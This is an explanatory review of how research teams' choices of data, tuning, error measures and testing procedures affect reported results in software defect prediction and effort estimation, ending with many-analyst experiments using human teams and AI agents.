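Suppose first that a group picks its data, and the data affect the score. To measure the group's whole influence, an analyst should then leave the data out of the model, because including them would remove the influence that passes through the choice of data. Under this assumption, the group accounts for the full 31%.

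Now suppose the data come first. A company opens its records to a few researchers, who start working together as a result. The data then influence both who is in the group and what score it gets. Frattini and colleagues call such a variable a confounder, and the model has to include it. The group's share would then be only what remains after accounting for the data, which is about 11% in the 2014 tables, before any interactions.

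Both situations probably occur in the sample. Only researchers with access to Microsoft's records could have produced the four results on Windows Vista. But about four fifths of the results use NASA or Eclipse data, which were open to everyone, and Shepperd and colleagues suggest that groups chose data largely because it was easy to get. For these results, the groups seem more likely to have chosen their data than to have formed because of it. That favours treating data as a channel for the group's influence in most of the sample, but this argument rests on plausibility and neither paper tested it.

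The same reasoning applies to input metrics. A group that measures code changes as well as code size may get better predictions on Eclipse. The group chose those metrics, but calling that choice researcher bias is misleading, because the group may just have used better information.

Frattini and colleagues also warn about colliders, which are variables that both the supposed cause and the outcome influence. A model that includes a collider can show an association where there is no causal effect. Selecting cases by a collider can do the same, and publication could be a collider here. If well-known groups could publish mediocre scores but unknown groups needed high ones, groups would differ in a sample of published results even if they all built equally good classifiers. No ordering of the four factors would correct this.

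The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In their reply, Shepperd and colleagues call the group a likely "proxy" for other factors and say that researchers control many of these. The critics see a threat of bias when researchers keep to the same data and metrics. They recommend that groups use a wider range of both, and Shepperd and colleagues agree. The two sides still disagree about how much of the group effect would remain if every group did this. The NASA results suggest that some of it would, and possibly a good deal.

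### What the dispute means for comparing methods

One classifier's advantage over another may depend on who runs the test or on the data they use. Only interactions like these can reverse a ranking of classifiers, but neither paper discusses them in much detail.

The re-analyses contain evidence of both. On NASA data, the group-by-classifier interaction accounts for 7.8% of the variation and the classifier itself for 4.9%. The interaction is only moderately significant (p = 0.013), and part of its share is due to chance. In the critics' metrics model of the Eclipse data, the interaction between metrics and classifier has a partial eta squared of 0.163, compared with 0.113 for the classifier. Some of that is also due to chance, but it suggests that which classifier performs best may depend on the kind of input metric. Groups differ in the kind they use, so a group-by-method interaction can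 arise without any difference in skill or expectations.

The critics' group model on Eclipse shows hardly any interaction between group and classifier (0.022). This is only weak evidence against an interaction, because group and classifier overlap so heavily in the Eclipse data that few groups can have tried the same classifiers.

### Later analyses

Nobody seems to have re-analysed the 600 results since the reply, although the data were public. *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) cites all three papers from the exchange, but its case study is a different dispute about programming languages and code quality.

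Researchers could still reanalyse the old data with a mixed model, which treats papers, groups and data sets as separate sources of variation. The model would account for the similarity between results from the same paper and give a margin of error for each source's share. It could also use the 87 individual data sets instead of the 24 broad families, and include each data set's fault rate. If the group's share on NASA data then fell from 21% to a few per cent, the critics would be largely right about NASA as well as Eclipse. If the share hardly changed, differences in data would be a poor explanation for it.

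Even this model couldn't separate a group's effect from the effect of its data if no other group used that data. Separating them would take new experiments in which several groups work on the same data.

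## What do reviews of effort estimation show?

Effort estimation has a long record of conflicting results, but nobody has shown that it is a second case of the group effect. The reviews count which method won in each study, and other work traces many of the conflicts to how researchers ran the comparisons. No study seems to have measured what share of the variation in results is associated with the research group. The measured group effect therefore still comes from defect prediction alone, and in 2014 Shepperd and colleagues left it to future research whether their finding holds elsewhere.

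The reviews are also useful because they cover studies that rank two estimation methods by trying both on the same projects. Conflicts between these rankings are closer to what matters for choosing a method than the 31% in the 2014 study, which needn't affect a ranking. However, such conflicts can also arise by chance.

### Counting the winners

Shepperd and MacDonell list three questions that reviewers had failed to settle, including whether experts or formal models estimate effort better. Jørgensen covered 15 studies in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*. Five favoured experts, five favoured models and five found no difference.

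The next question is whether estimation by analogy beats regression. Estimation by analogy predicts a project's effort from the most similar completed projects. *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, by Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd, gives the example of a new project with 1,300 function points. The closest completed project has 1,282 and took 22,670 hours, so that is the prediction. The estimator can also average over several close projects. Regression instead fits one formula to all the completed projects. Mair and Shepperd's 2005 review found 20 studies that compared the two, of which nine favoured analogy and seven favoured regression.

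In 2007, Kitchenham, Mendes and Travassos found seven studies comparing effort estimates based on a company's own past projects with estimates based on data from other companies. The company's own data did better in four of them, and the other three found no significant difference.

*Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) found experts more accurate than formal models in ten of 16 studies. *Estimating software project effort using analogies* (Shepperd, 2025) compares the 2005 count with a later review by Idri and colleagues, which favoured analogy 36 to 4.

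| Comparison | Unit counted | First better | Second better | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts or models, earlier review | 15 studies | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Experts or models, 2007 review | 16 studies | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Analogy or regression, Mair and Shepperd | 20 studies | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Analogy or regression, Idri and colleagues | 40 study–data set pairs | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Local or cross-company data | 7 studies | 4 | 0 | 3 |

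The results on local data are the least contradictory of the three, because no study found that data from other companies gave better estimates. A study that found no significant difference may just have had too few projects to detect one.

A split of nine to seven is harder to interpret. We would expect roughly this result if the methods were equally good and the wins were due to chance, but also if each method were clearly better on some data or when used by some researchers. We can't distinguish these possibilities by counting wins, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

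The 36 to 4 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each of the 40 comparisons is for one study on one data set. A paper that tests analogy on nine data sets can supply nine of them, all with the same team, settings and measure of error. If that team's procedure favours analogy, all nine share the bias. Shepperd thinks the two reviews may disagree because they use different units. He concludes only that analogy is competitive with regression, which seems about right.

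Mair and Shepperd (2006), in *Looking at Comparisons of Regression and Analogy-based Software Project Cost Prediction*, re-examined their 20 studies to find out why the results conflicted. They found little consistency in method or outcome and recommended more uniform protocols. When procedures differ this much, it is hard to tell which difference produced which result.

### Experts, models and the people who built the models

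Jørgensen's 2007 review is the most detailed of these, and it also takes some account of the researchers' own interests.

The experts' advantage was smaller than his ten-to-six count may suggest. When he weighted the 12 studies that reported percentage errors by their number of estimates, the average error was 99% for experts and 107% for models. Without the laboratory study that had the worst estimates, the average was 78% for both. Of the six field studies, three favored experts and three favored models.

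Only four of the 16 studies gave experts and models the same information. In the others, the experts had more. The experts' average error was 157% when they had only the model's inputs and 36% when they had more. That gap probably overstates the value of the extra information, because one of the four studies included an expert whose experience was in military software and whose average error was 1,107%. Jørgensen also warns that the tasks in the two sets of studies may not have been equally difficult.

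The field studies have a different problem, because companies don't assign methods to projects at random. Jørgensen describes a company where estimates made with a model were significantly more accurate than those made by judgment alone. But the company rarely used the model early in a project, and never when the estimator lacked experience of similar work. When he and Grimstad compared only tasks of similar difficulty, the advantage disappeared. This is the same kind of confounding as in the defect prediction dispute, except that here task difficulty is correlated with the method rather than with the research group.

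In eight of the 16 studies, the researchers who evaluated a model had also built it. Jørgensen calls this a possible "vested interest" in showing that the model works. Experts beat the models in six of these eight studies according to his table, which averages all the models in each study. In his text, he considers only the researchers' own models and counts five. In the other eight studies, experts and models won four each. So there is no sign that models did better when their builders ran the test, though eight studies could easily miss a moderate effect.

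This is also a weak test of the "pet algorithm" explanation from the 2014 study, because experts don't need tuning, so a careless researcher has less opportunity to put the competing method at a disadvantage. Selective publication could also hide an effect. Jørgensen suggests that researchers may have left some results unpublished because their own model lost to the experts. He also records only the interest of model builders, not that of researchers who have argued for years that expert judgment is underrated.

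### How the measure of error can pick the winner

Many older studies of effort estimation report the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE). If $y_i$ is the actual effort of project $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted effort, then for $n$ projects

$$\text{MMRE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|y_i-\hat{y}_i|}{y_i}$$

This is the percentage measure from the earlier example of the 10-hour and 100-hour projects. It caps the error of an underestimate at 100% but sets no limit on the error of an overestimate.

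MMRE can make an absurd prediction look better than random guessing. Predicting zero hours for every project gives an MMRE of exactly 100%. Random guessing has an MMRE of 237% on Telecom1, a data set of 18 projects that Shepperd and MacDonell re-examined, so by this measure predicting zero hours is more than twice as good as guessing.

Shepperd and MacDonell call their own measure, the comparison with random guessing, standardised accuracy (SA). If MAR is the mean absolute residual, then

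$$\text{SA} = 100\left(1-\frac{\text{MAR}_{\text{method}}}{\text{MAR}_{\text{guessing}}}\right)$$

A perfect method scores 100% and guessing scores 0%. The researcher repeats the guessing about 1,000 times, which also shows how well a lucky guesser could do. If a method's error is lower than in 95% of those rounds, its score is unlikely to be due to luck.

Replacing MMRE doesn't remove every conflict between measures. In *Using Chronological Splitting to Compare Cross- and Single-company Effort Models*, Lokan and Mendes (2009) used 450 projects from one company and 741 from other companies to test whether local data give better estimates. They couldn't reach a consistent answer because different accuracy measures gave contradictory results. All of these results came from one team, so conflicts in the literature can arise without any difference between teams.

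The same thing happened in the 2026 experiment with language models that Shetty and colleagues ran on story points. They scored predictions with two correlation coefficients. Pearson's measures how closely predicted and actual values follow a straight line, and Spearman's considers only whether they come in the same order. Two of the four language models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, beat the trained deep learning models on average by both measures. For the other two, the answer depends on the coefficient:

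| Model | Average Pearson | Average Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two trained models | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, no examples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano, no examples | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Shetty and colleagues suggest that these two models ranked the tasks well but misjudged each project's scale. If a model predicted twice the right number of points for every task, a team planning its work from those predictions would quickly notice the error. Neither coefficient would show it, because doubling every prediction leaves both correlations unchanged.

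### Three published studies, scored again

Shepperd and MacDonell applied standardised accuracy to three published studies, all of which Shepperd had co-written. They chose the studies mainly for convenience and said it was "depressingly easy" to find problems with published conclusions.

| Study and data | Method | MMRE | MAR | Standardised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, 16 projects | Variant of analogy | 99% | 331.6 | −17% |
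| | Regression to the mean | 84% | 291.6 | −3% |
| 1997, 18 projects | Analogy | 39% | 136.0 | 49.5% |
| | Stepwise regression | 86% | 124.7 | 53.7% |
| 2002, 77 projects | Standard analogy | 52% | 2,265 | 45.4% |
| | Analogy with selected attributes | 46% | 1,794 | 56.8% |
| | Analogy with selected attributes and projects | 31% | 1,346 | 67.6% |

The 2005 study tested a proposal by Jørgensen and colleagues to correct estimates for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme values to be followed by more ordinary ones. The corrected method had smaller errors than the variant of analogy, as the proposal predicted. But both methods did worse than random guessing on these 16 projects, so comparing them means little. Measured by MMRE, the corrected method misleadingly looked slightly better than guessing, which had an MMRE of 86%.

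In their 1997 study, Shepperd and Schofield concluded from MMRE that analogy was much better than regression on Telecom1. Regression is slightly ahead on average absolute error, but the difference is well within chance (p = 0.71), so the corrected conclusion is a tie.

One project shows how MMRE went wrong. Analogy predicted an effort of 123 for a project whose actual effort was 992. That miss makes up over a third of analogy's total absolute error on the 18 projects, but only about an eighth of its total percentage error, because it was an underestimate.

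The 2002 study reached the right ranking but overstated its importance. The first of its two refinements selects which project attributes to use for finding analogies, and the second, added to the first, selects which completed projects to use. Both gave statistically significant improvements. Shepperd and MacDonell divided each improvement in average error by the standard deviation of the errors of standard analogy, which gave 0.18 for the first refinement and 0.35 for both together. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, so a project manager might not find the first refinement worth the trouble.

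The three studies show that the method a paper reports as best can depend on the measure used, and that this method may have no predictive value. The studies were chosen for convenience, so they can't show how common these problems are.

### A thousand studies of the same population

With real data, nobody knows which method ought to win. Myrtveit and colleagues got around this in 2005 by inventing a population of projects for which they knew the answer. They based it on 40 Finnish projects and assumed that effort follows the formula

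$$\text{effort} = 5.47 \times \text{size}^{1.05} \times \text{random factor}$$

with size in function points. The random factor is large. A project one standard deviation above the typical effort for its size takes about 2.2 times as long as the typical one.

They then drew 1,000 samples of 40 projects each. In every sample they predicted each project's effort from the other 39, once by regression and once by analogy, and recorded which method had the lower average error. Each sample is like a separate published study. The regression used the correct type of formula, so if the comparison procedure is reliable, regression should nearly always have the lower error.

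| Measure of error | Share of samples won by analogy | Share won by regression |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to actual effort (MMRE) | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Relative to predicted effort (MMER) | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Absolute error (MAR) | 15.4% | 84.6% |

Comparing methods by MMRE leads to the wrong choice almost every time. Myrtveit and colleagues tuned the analogy method by using the number of similar projects that minimised whichever measure they were applying. With MMRE, this tuning favours predictions that are too low. Regression is fitted to the middle of the data, so it gains no such advantage. MMER divides by the prediction instead of the actual effort, so it penalises low predictions and favours regression.

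Suppose two teams each study their own sample of 40 projects from this population, with equal skill and no preference for either method. If one uses MMRE and the other uses MMER, they will reach opposite conclusions about 97% of the time. If both use absolute error, they will still disagree about 26% of the time, because their samples differ. A literature made up of such studies would contain many conflicting results even if research groups influenced the results only through their choice of measure.

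That choice could produce a group-by-method interaction. If one group always reports MMRE and another always reports MMER, the first will keep finding that analogy is more accurate and the second that regression is. An analysis of variance on a common measure, as in the 2014 study, would remove this source of disagreement, unless the groups had also used their preferred measure to tune their methods.

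The simulation covers only one population, one input variable and one alternative to regression, and it doesn't test whether each win is statistically significant. It also assumes that the regression formula has the right form. Real projects may not follow any simple formula, in which case analogy might actually be the better method in some of the comparisons it wins. Myrtveit and colleagues expected similar results for neural networks and decision trees but left that for others to test. Their main finding holds despite these limits, because changing the measure reversed the result on the same 1,000 samples.

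### A preferred outcome in 1997

In their 1997 paper, Shepperd and Schofield tested ANGEL, their tool for estimation by analogy, on nine data sets with 275 projects in total. Analogy did as well as stepwise regression or better on all nine. Shepperd and MacDonell later corrected the paper's result on Telecom1. Shepperd's 2025 retrospective on the paper is unusually direct: "it is undeniable we had a preferred outcome".

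He believes the preference could have influenced how the two researchers reported their results and the choices they made in the analysis, but he insists that any bias was subconscious. To reduce such bias, he suggests registering a study's plan in advance and using blind analysis. Researchers have since tried blind analysis on effort data.

An admission like this is better evidence that the researchers had a preference than that it changed the result. Shepperd doesn't identify a decision that he and Schofield would have made differently without the preference. Their most damaging choice was to use MMRE, and they had a reason other than this preference. They knew the measure was lopsided but used it so that readers could compare their results with other people's. Shepperd now thinks this was a poor argument that can leave a field "mired in the past".

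The example also shows a limit of the group-effect approach. If every research group adopts the same flawed measure because the others use it, they may all favour the same wrong method. Their results would then agree, and a study of differences between groups would not detect the error.

Nobody can now repeat the 1997 analysis exactly to see how much depended on such choices. Some of the data sets have disappeared from the web, and the original version of ANGEL needs components from the Windows 95 era that no longer run. The later Java version includes changes that prevent an exact reproduction.

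Shepperd co-wrote most of this criticism of effort estimation, namely the 2005 review, the simulation and the re-examination of the three studies, as well as the 2014 paper on defect prediction. Because results may depend on the research group, it would be better to have evidence from other groups too.

### Deep learning, tested by a second team

In *Agile Effort Estimation*, Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022) of University College London repeated a study of Deep-SE, a deep learning system that predicts story points from a task's title and description. Choetkiertikul and colleagues introduced Deep-SE in 2019 and tested it on 23,313 tasks from 16 open-source projects. They reported that it beat both simple baselines and an older method based on word frequencies in every case.

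Tawosi and colleagues used the original data, the same split into training and test tasks, and the published code with some errors corrected. They also added a larger data set of 31,960 tasks from 26 projects. One baseline predicts the median of past story points for every new task. Deep-SE was significantly better than this baseline in only 8 of 42 cases, and significantly better than the older method in 9 of 32.

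Deep-SE may still have had a lower average error in some of the other comparisons, since a lower error can fail a significance test, especially when the improvement is small. A third team, Abadeer and Sabetzadeh, tested Deep-SE on 4,727 tasks from a healthcare data company and found a statistically significant but small advantage over the baselines. Together, the three results suggest that Deep-SE may help a little on some projects.

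Tawosi and colleagues also noticed a problem in how the 2019 study had tested predictions for new projects. Choetkiertikul and colleagues had trained Deep-SE on tasks from one project and tested it on another without checking the dates. In 11 of those 16 experiments, over 97% of the training tasks dated from after the test project had started, so no company could have made those predictions at the time.

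Replications like this hold much more constant than the 2014 meta-analysis could, because a second team uses the same method and some of the same data. But one replication of one method isn't enough to estimate what share of the variation in results is due to the research group. That estimate would require many teams to run the same set of methods.

The clearest case involves GPT2SP, a later system by Fu and Tantithamthavorn. Tantithamthavorn had led the 2016 critique of the defect prediction study. They reported that GPT2SP's average error was 6% to 47% lower than Deep-SE's on the same 16 projects. When Tawosi and colleagues tried the published code, they found a bug in the calculation of the error. With the bug fixed, GPT2SP beat both Deep-SE and the median baseline in only six of the 16 projects. Its advantage was statistically significant in three projects against the median and in two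 against Deep-SE. Tawosi and colleagues corrected only how the code computed the error, so the choice of data and skill in tuning the system cannot explain the change in results. Fu and Tantithamthavorn's public code now includes the correction.

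## Through which choices does a research team change its result?

A bug in the code for one method, like the one in GPT2SP, changes only that method's score, so it can reverse a ranking. Other choices, such as testing on a program whose faults are easy to predict, move all of a team's scores together without changing the ranking. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these choices separately, and most of them move all the scores but affect some methods more than others.

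### Tuning one method harder than another

Most classifiers have settings that must be fixed before training. A random forest, for instance, classifies each module by a vote among many decision trees, and the researcher can choose the number of trees. Otherwise, the software uses its default, which is 10, 50, 100 or 500 trees depending on the package.

Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues measured how much such settings affect defect prediction in *The Impact of Automated Parameter Optimization on Defect Prediction Models* (2018). They trained 26 kinds of classifier on 18 data sets, once with default settings and once with the best settings an automatic search found. Their main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen faulty module as riskier than a randomly chosen fault-free one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores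 1.

Tuning made a noticeable difference to 16 of the 26 classifiers. C5.0 gained the most, with a median increase in AUC of 0.27. It can build a series of decision trees, each concentrating on the modules that earlier trees got wrong, but by default it builds only one. Tuning raised the number to 40. C5.0 rose from the ninth rank to the first, where each rank holds classifiers of about equal performance. Random forest hardly changed and stayed in the second rank.

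A team that favours neural networks might tune its own network and leave C5.0 on its default settings. One type of neural network reaches the second rank when tuned, level with random forest, so it should easily beat an untuned C5.0. If the team tuned both, C5.0 should come out ahead. Uneven tuning can therefore reverse a ranking without the team doing anything that looks improper.

Treating every method alike doesn't fully solve this. Random forest outperforms C5.0 when all methods use their default settings, but the order reverses when all are tuned. Even a team with no favourite can therefore get a ranking that depends on how someone else chose the defaults.

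The experiment shows how uneven tuning could affect results, but it doesn't measure how often teams tune unevenly. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues cite a finding by Fu and others that 80% of 50 highly cited defect prediction studies relied on default settings. In those studies, the lack of tuning was probably a bigger problem than selective tuning of a favoured method. Tuning also contributes to the group effect, since a team that tunes everything will report higher scores for most methods than a team that tunes nothing.

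### Letting the test data into training

Shepperd points out in his 2025 retrospective that researchers can easily let information about the test modules into training by accident. This happens, for example, when a researcher uses all the data to pick the most useful input metrics before splitting the data into training and test sets.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A researcher has 100 modules, half of them faulty, and 1,000 worthless metrics, whose value for each module is set by a coin toss. If heads predicts a fault, a typical metric will be right for about 50 modules, but the best of the 1,000 will be right for about 66 by chance. If the researcher picks that metric using all 100 modules and then splits them into training and test sets, it will still be right for about 66% of the test modules on average, however careful the split. On new modules, it would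 be right about half the time.

*A General Software Defect-Proneness Prediction Framework* (Song and colleagues, 2011) objected that an influential earlier experiment had selected metrics with the test modules included. If a team selects metrics once and gives the same set to every classifier, this leak of test data should raise all the scores, though not necessarily equally. If the selection is part of the team's own method, only that method benefits.

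Some studies don't test on unseen modules. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, checked a random sample of 101 papers published between 2019 and 2023. They found no such test in 24 papers and couldn't tell whether another seven had one.

There is a subtler problem when the data have dates. The usual test in effort estimation leaves out one project, predicts it from all the others, and repeats this for every project. Many of those other projects finished later than the one being predicted, so no real estimator could have used them. Sigweni, Shepperd and Turchi (2016), in *Realistic Assessment of Software Effort Estimation Models*, compared this with a test in time order, which predicts each project only from those that finished before it. They used three versions of estimation by analogy, which differ in how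 much weight they give to each project attribute. The table shows the median absolute error over all three:

| Data set | Leave one out | Time order | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desharnais, 77 projects | 1,357 | 1,576 | 16% |
| Finnish, 406 projects | 1,359 | 1,923 | 41% |

Part of the increase may come from having less data to predict from, rather than from losing access to later projects. In time order, the early predictions use only a handful of projects, whereas leave-one-out testing always uses nearly the whole data set. Whatever the cause, two equally skilled teams would report quite different errors if they used different tests.

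This choice seems mainly to shift all the scores. The Desharnais data showed no sign that it affected the three versions differently (p = 0.67). The Finnish data showed some (p = 0.046), but that is weak evidence when it comes from one of two data sets. Earlier studies also reached different conclusions about whether time order matters. Lokan and Mendes found that it made no difference, while MacDonell and Shepperd found that it did, in a study of just 16 projects.

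### Choosing the performance measure

The average percentage error (MMRE) can pick the wrong winner in effort estimation, and defect prediction has a similar problem with a measure called F1. It combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The formula omits true negatives. That is reasonable for a search engine, where nobody can count the irrelevant pages it correctly left out, but less so for software, where a team saves testing effort each time it correctly skips a fault-free module.

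Suppose 40 of 100 modules are faulty. One rule flags every module, and a more selective classifier flags only 20, of which 16 are faulty:

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Selective classifier | 16 | 4 | 24 | 56 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

F1 puts the useless rule first, while MCC gives it zero.

Yao and Shepperd (2021), in *The impact of using biased performance metrics on software defect prediction research*, examined how often F1 and MCC disagree about which of two classifiers is better. They found 38 papers that reported both measures and took every case in which a paper compared two classifiers on the same data. In 2,737 of these 12,471 comparisons (21.95%), the classifier with the higher F1 had the lower MCC.

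Small differences are the least reliable. Sorting the comparisons into three groups by the size of the difference in F1 gives:

| Difference in F1 | Comparisons | Changed direction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | 4,080 | 1,364 | 33% |
| Middle third | 4,438 | 943 | 21% |
| Largest third | 3,953 | 430 | 11% |

Yao and Shepperd's counts imply that a result in the smallest group (a difference under about 0.03) has a one in three chance of pointing the wrong way. They write that the chance is one in two, but they seem to have read odds of 0.5, meaning one result that changes direction for every two that hold, as a probability. The 11% in the last row is more worrying, because readers tend to trust large differences.

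These are disagreements between F1 and MCC, and calling them errors assumes that MCC is right. A company that would much rather waste testing than miss a fault might reasonably prefer another measure. But F1 isn't designed for that purpose either, and many researchers seem to use it out of habit. Of the 97 papers on classifiers in the sample that Destefanis and colleagues audited, 61 used F1 and only 17 used MCC.

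A team's choice of measure favours some methods over others, even when the team applies the same measure to all of them. F1 tends to favour methods that flag many modules as faulty, because it doesn't count the fault-free modules they correctly leave unflagged. The 2014 study converted every result to MCC, so F1 could have affected its findings only through how teams tuned their classifiers or which ones they published.

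### Reporting some results and miscalculating others

Selective reporting is harder to measure because unreported results can't be counted, but the audit does show how much room there is for it. By the medians Destefanis and colleagues give, a typical paper tests five classifiers on ten data sets with three performance measures, producing 150 results. If one of the five classifiers is the team's own, there are 120 comparisons in which it can beat a rival.

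Of the 101 papers, 46 used significance tests, and 18 of those did not correct for running many tests. The median number of tests was 24, and one paper ran 704. With 24 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 71% even if all the methods are equally good.

False alarms of this kind can favour either side, so they bias the result only when a team chooses which ones to report. Choosing between versions of a method has a more direct effect. Suppose a team tries five equally good versions of its own classifier, and chance gives their MCC values a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the five will score about 0.06 above their average. The median difference between two classifiers in the papers that Yao and Shepperd collected was 0.068, so reporting only the best version could create an advantage of nearly the usual size. If the team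 picks the best of five versions for every method, all the scores rise and the comparison stays roughly fair.

Research teams also make plain mistakes. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) checked 49 defect prediction papers for results that can't be right, such as a confusion matrix that implies a different fault rate from the one in the data. They found demonstrable errors in 22 papers. In 16, the reported numbers contradicted each other, and in seven, the significance tests lacked a proper correction (one paper had both problems).

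Of the 2,456 results, 262 were inconsistent, or about 15% of those that had enough detail to check. The true error rate is probably higher, since a wrong number can still be consistent with the others. But a mistyped digit counts as much as a serious bug, and Shepperd and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the errors changed a paper's conclusions.

Typing errors should mostly add noise. A bug in code that all the methods share would shift every score, and a bug in one method's code would help or hurt that method. Bugs that favor a team's own method may also go unnoticed for longer, because people look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them. This is a guess, and the 2019 check doesn't show which method each error helped.

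### Giving many teams the same data

All of these experiments vary one choice and hold the rest fixed, so they don't show how much real teams would differ if each made all the choices itself. A many-analyst experiment comes closer to showing this, because its organisers give independent teams the same data and question and compare their answers. This removes the overlap between group and data that made the 2014 study hard to interpret.

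An early example is *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn and colleagues, 2018), which asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates of the odds for darker-skinned players ranged from slightly lower than for lighter-skinned players (a ratio of 0.89) to almost three times as high (2.93). Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias. The analysts' expertise and prior beliefs explained little of the variation in their results.

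Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) did the same with brain scans. They gave 70 teams scans of 108 people making risky decisions, and each team tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses, each about activity in one brain region (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*). *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the experiment, lists the share of teams that answered yes to each hypothesis. The teams largely agreed on one hypothesis, to which 84% said yes, and on some others, to which about 6% did. On five hypotheses, between a fifth and two fifths said yes.

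Yes-or-no answers can exaggerate disagreement, because two teams with nearly the same estimate may fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. Some experiments also find more agreement. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 teams analysed recordings of brain activity measured with light, and at least 80% of them agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about the whole group of participants. Unlike the football study, this one links the results to the analysts' experience.

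The most thorough attempt to explain the differences is by Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result. The 71 teams with numerical results submitted 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter showed a significant negative effect, 17% a significant positive effect, and the rest no significant effect.

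The teams' written verdicts were just as mixed. Some teams gave separate verdicts for two measures of immigration, which made 89 in total. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and concluded in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

Breznau and colleagues then recorded 166 features of the models and the teams, from the choice of variables to the researchers' attitudes. They tried to predict the results from the 107 features that at least three teams shared. Design choices explained 2.6% of the total variation in the estimates and researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%, which left over 95% unexplained.

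The unexplained 95% must also come from choices, or from combinations of choices that the analysis missed, because the same code run on the same data gives the same number. The analysis left out 59 features because only one or two teams had them, and with so few teams it could test only a handful of combinations at once. Much of the variation is also between models by the same team. The explained share rises to about 18% for differences between the teams' average results.

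The question was also loosely specified. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) accept a critic's point that hypotheses should be specified more carefully, but answer that they meant to imitate a common situation in social science. That is fair, but it means some teams were probably answering different questions. A defect prediction experiment leaves less room for this because everyone at least agrees on what counts as a correct prediction.

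### Did the teams' opinions matter after all?

Before the teams saw any data, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, found that these answers did predict the teams' results. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increases support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, skills and size, the gap was large enough to move an estimate from the 16th percentile of all results to the 63rd. Five design choices accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

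They explain the earlier null result with an argument also used in the dispute over defect prediction. The 2022 analysis put researchers' opinions and design choices in the same model, so its estimate of the influence of opinions left out any influence they have through those choices.

That argument is sound, but the finding may not be. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers and traced them to a coding error that had in effect dropped 80 estimates from four teams whose results went against the pattern. With the error corrected, the link is no longer statistically significant. It also disappears if one builds the outcome and weights the models as the 2022 paper did.

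So far, this experiment offers no solid evidence that researchers' opinions moved their estimates. The raw averages were close, at 0.014 for teams in favour of immigration and −0.019 for teams against, and the large gap appeared only after the adjustments. Still, a non-significant result from 71 teams, few of which opposed immigration, can't rule out that opinions had a moderate influence.

### AI agents as analysts

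Many independent analyses are easier to collect from AI agents than from human teams, because recruiting 70 teams is slow and a human team cannot forget its first analysis and start again. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents tested a preset hypothesis on each of three data sets, including the football data, while the researchers varied the language model and the wording of the instructions. The agents' estimates varied widely, and separate runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis.

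*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares AI agents' estimates with those of human teams in a many-analyst study of social policy. The estimates mostly agreed, with one systematic exception. The agents could also reproduce the general conclusions of an earlier paper, but they matched its exact numbers only when they had its code.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gives the clearest account of where the differences come from. In the study, 150 agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models analysed the same New York Stock Exchange trading records. One hypothesis was about the trend in trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. Both measures are common in the published literature.

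For some hypotheses, a single choice like this explained almost all of the variance between agents, up to 95%. For another, about one component of trading costs, the most important choice explained only 14%. The contrast with the 2.6% in the immigration study is probably due largely to the task. A recorded choice can explain more of the variance when there are few possible choices and nearly all of them are recorded. The trading questions were narrower, so there were fewer ways to answer them, and the agents never tried some of the choices that human researchers propose.

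These experiments are all limited as evidence about research groups. Each team usually analysed one data set once, so we can't distinguish a team's lasting habits from choices it might make differently next week. The teams were also estimating an effect, not comparing their own methods with a rival's. The experiments show that sharing data doesn't make results agree, but they don't measure how often teams would disagree about which of two methods is better.

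### Researchers with a favourite therapy

Psychotherapy researchers have studied that last problem directly. Researchers who run a trial comparing two therapies have often developed, taught or practised one of them. Psychologists call a researcher's belief that one treatment is better "allegiance", and they have checked whether it correlates with the trial's result.

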